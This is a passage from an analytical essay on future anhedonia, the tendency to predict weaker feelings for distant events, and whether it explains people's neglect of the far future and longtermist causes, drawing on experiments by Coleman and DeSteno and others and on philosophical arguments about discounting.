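The assumption that the prior mean is zero matters a lot. Gabaix and Laibson defend it by arguing that good and bad events are both common, that even pleasant events use up time or money, and that people may judge events against what they already expected. If the mean is some other value m, the average estimate becomes m + D(t) × (u − m), which moves towards m as the event gets further away. A mildly pleasant event can then look better from a distance, as when the prior mean is 1 and the event is worth 0.5.

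This makes the model hard to apply to the 2008 experiments. Most adults know how it feels to receive $20. If a woman knows that such gifts usually please her at about 7, her prior mean for the later $20 should be about 7, and shrinking towards it would leave her forecast unchanged. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to let people use a reward's present value as a guide to its future value, which works best when that value is stable. The model therefore fits the 42 people in Experiment 1b who expected equal pleasure from a coffee card at either date better than it fits the 22 who expected less pleasure later. It gives a stronger reason for people to expect weaker feelings from unfamiliar events, for which they have no such guide.

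## What follows for the far future

Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In his 2022 report on affective forecasting for the Happier Lives Institute, Matthew Coleman argued that future anhedonia "likely contributes to people's aversion or apathy towards longtermism", because people imagine very distant events as less intense.

He gave no data on longtermism. His evidence was the correlation that Kassam and colleagues found between future anhedonia and impatience for money. That correlation concerns people's own rewards, while longtermism concerns the lives of strangers over centuries. The argument needs four premises to connect them:

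1. People predict weaker feelings for events in their own lives that are months away.
2. The predicted feelings keep weakening over decades and centuries.
3. People also predict weaker feelings for strangers who are not yet born.
4. Predicting weaker feelings for those strangers leads people to give them lower priority.

The first premise has fair support for small gifts, although only a third of participants in Experiment 1b expected a coffee card to please them less later. The other three premises need separate evidence.

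### How the effect might grow with time

A drop in predicted happiness between today and one later date does not show how low predictions would be for an event a century away. Suppose people predict that an event a year away will feel 10% less intense than the same event today. Predicted intensity might stay at that level for all later dates, if people only distinguish "now" from "later". It might fall by another 10% with each additional year, or follow the curve 1 / (1 + kt) from Gabaix and Laibson's model, where t is the delay in years, which falls more and more slowly. With k set to 1/9, all three curves agree at one year.

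| Years away | One drop of 10% | 1 / (1 + kt) | 10% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.00003 |

If someone weighed other people's suffering by these numbers, a one-time drop would hardly affect her choices. She would rather spare 112 people an illness a century from now than spare 100 people the same illness today. If the drop recurred every year, she would help the 100 people today unless the later group were larger than 3.7 million. Future anhedonia could explain near-total neglect of the far future only if it kept growing in roughly this way.

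There is little evidence about which curve is right. Ekman and Lundberg's ratings fell roughly exponentially over very long periods, but they probably describe how people feel now. Coleman and DeSteno's *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* also measured present feelings, and its results suggest a flatter curve. In two experiments, people felt about half a point less distress, on a nine-point scale, over a stranger's suffering 25 years from now than over the same suffering today. In a third, average empathy was 5.33 for suffering 200 years away and 6.03 for suffering today. Making the delay eight times longer therefore added only about 0.2 points to the gap. The comparison is rough because the third experiment described the suffering differently and averaged distress with concern.

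People will not be alive to feel anything centuries from now, so over that timescale the second premise makes sense only as a claim about what they predict others will feel.

### From one's own feelings to those of strangers

Some philosophers object that people's preference for nearer pleasures is about their own experience, whereas their neglect of future generations is a social bias, a lack of concern for people who seem remote. People who want a treat today dislike waiting for it, but they won't live through the whole wait for a benefit that arrives after their death.

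Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit (1992) imagined a young person dying of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If Cleopatra cared less about people simply because they lived later, she should have cared more about a victim in 1522 than about one in 2022. It seems more likely that both would have been equally remote strangers to her, and that she would have cared more about a future queen than a future commoner.

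The experimental support for this objection is weaker than it looks. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) found that a bias about time disappeared when people judged events in someone else's life. But the philosopher Craig Callender, in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (2022), classes their work as a study of past discounting, or caring less about an experience once it is over. Their finding does not show that people are neutral between a stranger's near and distant future.

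The best reply is that the objection is about the weight D(t) in the earlier formula, while future anhedonia is about the predicted feeling u(t). A person could care as much about a stranger in 2200 as about her neighbour and still expect the stranger to suffer less from the same illness. The Happier Lives Institute notes that people often predict what others will feel by imagining how they themselves would feel. An illness in 2200 may therefore seem mild if it is hard to picture.

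People's attitudes to their own future may also be related to their attitudes to future generations. In *A future beyond ourselves*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) report studies of 11,261 Americans in which those who felt more connected to their future selves also felt more responsible for future generations. But this is a correlation, and it concerns people's sense of responsibility, not their predictions of what anyone will feel.

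Coleman and DeSteno tested the third premise more directly. They asked 399 people to imagine Mary breaking her ankle while jogging, in either 2022 or 2047, and to rate their own distress and her pain. In a second experiment, 672 people did the same for Mary starting to wheeze on a walk. Both times, people felt less distress when the event was in the future, but the pain they predicted for Mary was not detectably lower. Another 393 people rated only the pain of the broken ankle, averaging 7.51 for the present and 7.41 for the future.

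Coleman and DeSteno concluded that future anhedonia does not explain why people feel less for future sufferers. They are probably right, but in all three comparisons people predicted less pain in the future. Pooling the differences gives a drop of about 0.14 standard deviations, which would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The drop is small, at 0.1 to 0.2 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.9 points for the coffee card in Experiment 1b. It might reflect a reasonable hope that painkillers will be better in 2047.

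These experiments do not test how intensely we expect people not yet born to feel, because a woman who goes jogging in 2047 could easily be alive today. In the experiments set 200 years ahead, participants did not predict how much pain the sufferer would feel.

The distress ratings fit a different explanation of apathy about the future: people know that a future injury will hurt about as much as a present one, but it upsets them less now. When Mary's accident is set in 2047, distress about her ankle is an anticipatory emotion. If this explanation is right, telling people that future pain will be just as bad would change little, because they already believe it.

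### Whether weaker feelings lower people's priorities

Coleman and DeSteno also tested whether people give less to help those in the distant future. They offered 2,448 people the chance to donate up to $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that reduces air pollution, and later carried out the decisions of five randomly chosen participants. Some participants read that the charity helps people today, and others read that it helps people 200 years from now. On average, participants chose to donate $10.50 to help people today and $9.89 to help people in the future.

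Lower empathy accounted statistically for the difference in giving. But participants rated their empathy after deciding how much to give, so those who had given less may have reported less empathy to match. The difference was only 6%. If concern fell by 10% a year, less than a billionth of it would remain after 200 years. Donations are an imperfect measure of concern, since many people may give about half of what they have, but such a small difference is hard to reconcile with a steep decline in concern.

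The wheezing experiment complicates the fourth premise further. People who read about Mary in 2048 felt less distress than those who read about her in 2023, yet they agreed more strongly that future people's lives matter equally (4.33 against 3.81 on a seven-point scale). They were also less inclined to treat 3 people now rather than 300 people in 50 years. Distress still seemed to matter a little, because people who felt more of it also tended to value future lives more. But thinking about a particular future person seems to have raised concern more than the weaker distress lowered it.

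In their last experiment, Coleman and DeSteno asked some participants to spend 30 seconds picturing Mary's face and the sounds she would make as she suffered 200 years from now. This raised their empathy to about the level that other participants felt for Mary suffering today. But nobody spent 30 seconds picturing Mary suffering today, so the exercise might raise empathy in both cases and leave the gap unchanged. Coleman and DeSteno also did not measure whether people became more willing to help.

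In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether stronger feelings change what people support. They gave 1,654 American parents two descriptions of life in 2050, one following strong action on climate change and one following little action. Some parents read the descriptions in a factual report, and others read them in AI-generated letters written as if by a stranger living in 2050 or by their own child.

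The stranger's letters raised empathy for people living in 2050 by 0.63 points compared with the report, and the child's letters raised it by 0.54. Neither kind of letter detectably changed support for a package of climate policies or the share of parents who donated a $0.50 bonus to a tree-planting charity.

Parents with more empathy supported the policies more, by about 0.52 points on a seven-point scale for each point of empathy. If empathy caused that support and nothing offset it, the stranger's letters should have raised support by about 0.33 points. The actual change was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.18. So either empathy has less influence than the correlation suggests, or the letters also reduced support in some other way. They may have discouraged parents, who rated the better future as less likely after reading them.

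The donation result is less informative. The same calculation predicts that about 3 more parents in every 100 would donate, and the observed increases were 3 and 4 in every 100. The experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

Concern for future generations can also rise without trying to make their feelings more vivid. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports three studies with 8,775 participants. Some imagined leading a committee that protects future generations, and others worked through a philosophical argument about preventing harm to people in the future. Both exercises increased moral concern for future generations. When participants had a fixed amount of concern to divide, they took some from members of their own group. The researchers designed the exercises to strengthen people's sense of responsibility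 and their belief that they can make a difference.

None of these experiments tests the fourth premise directly. To do so, a researcher would have to change how strongly people expect future strangers to feel, leave everything else the same, and see whether those people's priorities change.

### Whether a misprediction can justify discounting

If all four premises were true, future anhedonia would help explain why people neglect the far future, but would not justify the neglect. Pigou thought people discount later pleasures because their "telescopic faculty" is defective, and in 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey blamed the discounting on "weakness of the imagination".

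Suppose an official can prevent migraines for 100 people today or for 110 people a century from now. She believes the later migraines will hurt 20% less, so she counts them as equivalent to 88 of today's and helps the people today. If the later migraines will in fact hurt just as much, her belief is mistaken and gives her no reason to value later relief less. She should compare 110 equal migraines with 100, whether she overestimated today's pain or underestimated the later pain.

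This argument does not work against someone who, like Ben in the earlier example, simply cares less about later happiness. Philosophers usually object to this attitude by arguing that a date is an arbitrary reason to care less about anything. They also point out that constant discounting at, for example, 5% a year would make one death today outweigh about 300 million deaths 400 years from now.

Economists are often more tolerant of discounting if the rate is constant. They worry that someone whose rate changes will abandon her own plans and that others could exploit this. For example, she may prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Callender replies in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that she has not changed her mind, because she holds both preferences today. She would contradict her plan only if she chose the $100 once the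 year had passed. Even that could be sensible if she had lost income in the meantime.

Callender also rejects the claim that discounting one's own future is always arbitrary. As time passes, people age, their tastes change and eventually they die. If a philosopher sets all this aside and asks whether time alone should matter, the answer would apply to a being very unlike us. Callender compares time to distance. People want to live far from a rubbish dump because of the smell and noise, and nobody asks whether they have a "pure" preference about distance.

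If Callender is right, Pigou and Ramsey were too quick to treat discounting as a defect. But he limits his argument to individuals, and his main reasons do not apply to future strangers. A woman of 60 can reasonably care less about whether her new roof will keep out the rain in 50 years, because she will probably not be there, but a leak then would be just as bad for the family living in the house as a leak today would be for her.

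### Reasons for discounting that remain

Even if people predicted their future feelings accurately, there would be at least three reasons to give less weight to future benefits. The first is uncertainty. The people a policy is meant to help may never exist, or their problem may disappear before the help arrives. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that something will make a benefit worthless, the benefit has about a 90% chance of keeping its value for a century and a 37% chance of keeping it for a thousand years. William Jevons thought that time itself should not influence a rational person, but he still allowed for uncertainty.

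Economic growth is a reason to discount money, though not welfare. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be about seven times richer in a century. On the common assumption that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income, an extra dollar would then add roughly a seventh as much welfare as it does today. So it is reasonable to predict that $20 will please a richer person less. But growth does not make a migraine hurt less, unless it pays for better treatment.

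People may also doubt that they can help people in the far future. A donor can be certain that people will suffer from air pollution in 200 years, and care about them as much as about anyone alive, but doubt that her $20 will still be helping by then. If $1,000 would certainly cure one person today, or have a 1% chance of curing 50 people in 2200, the expected number of cures is 1 today and 0.5 in 2200. She could choose to help today without discounting anyone's welfare. This doubt may also have lowered donations in Coleman and DeSteno's experiment. They told participants that even small donations make a big difference, but did not ask whether participants believed this about people 200 years from now.
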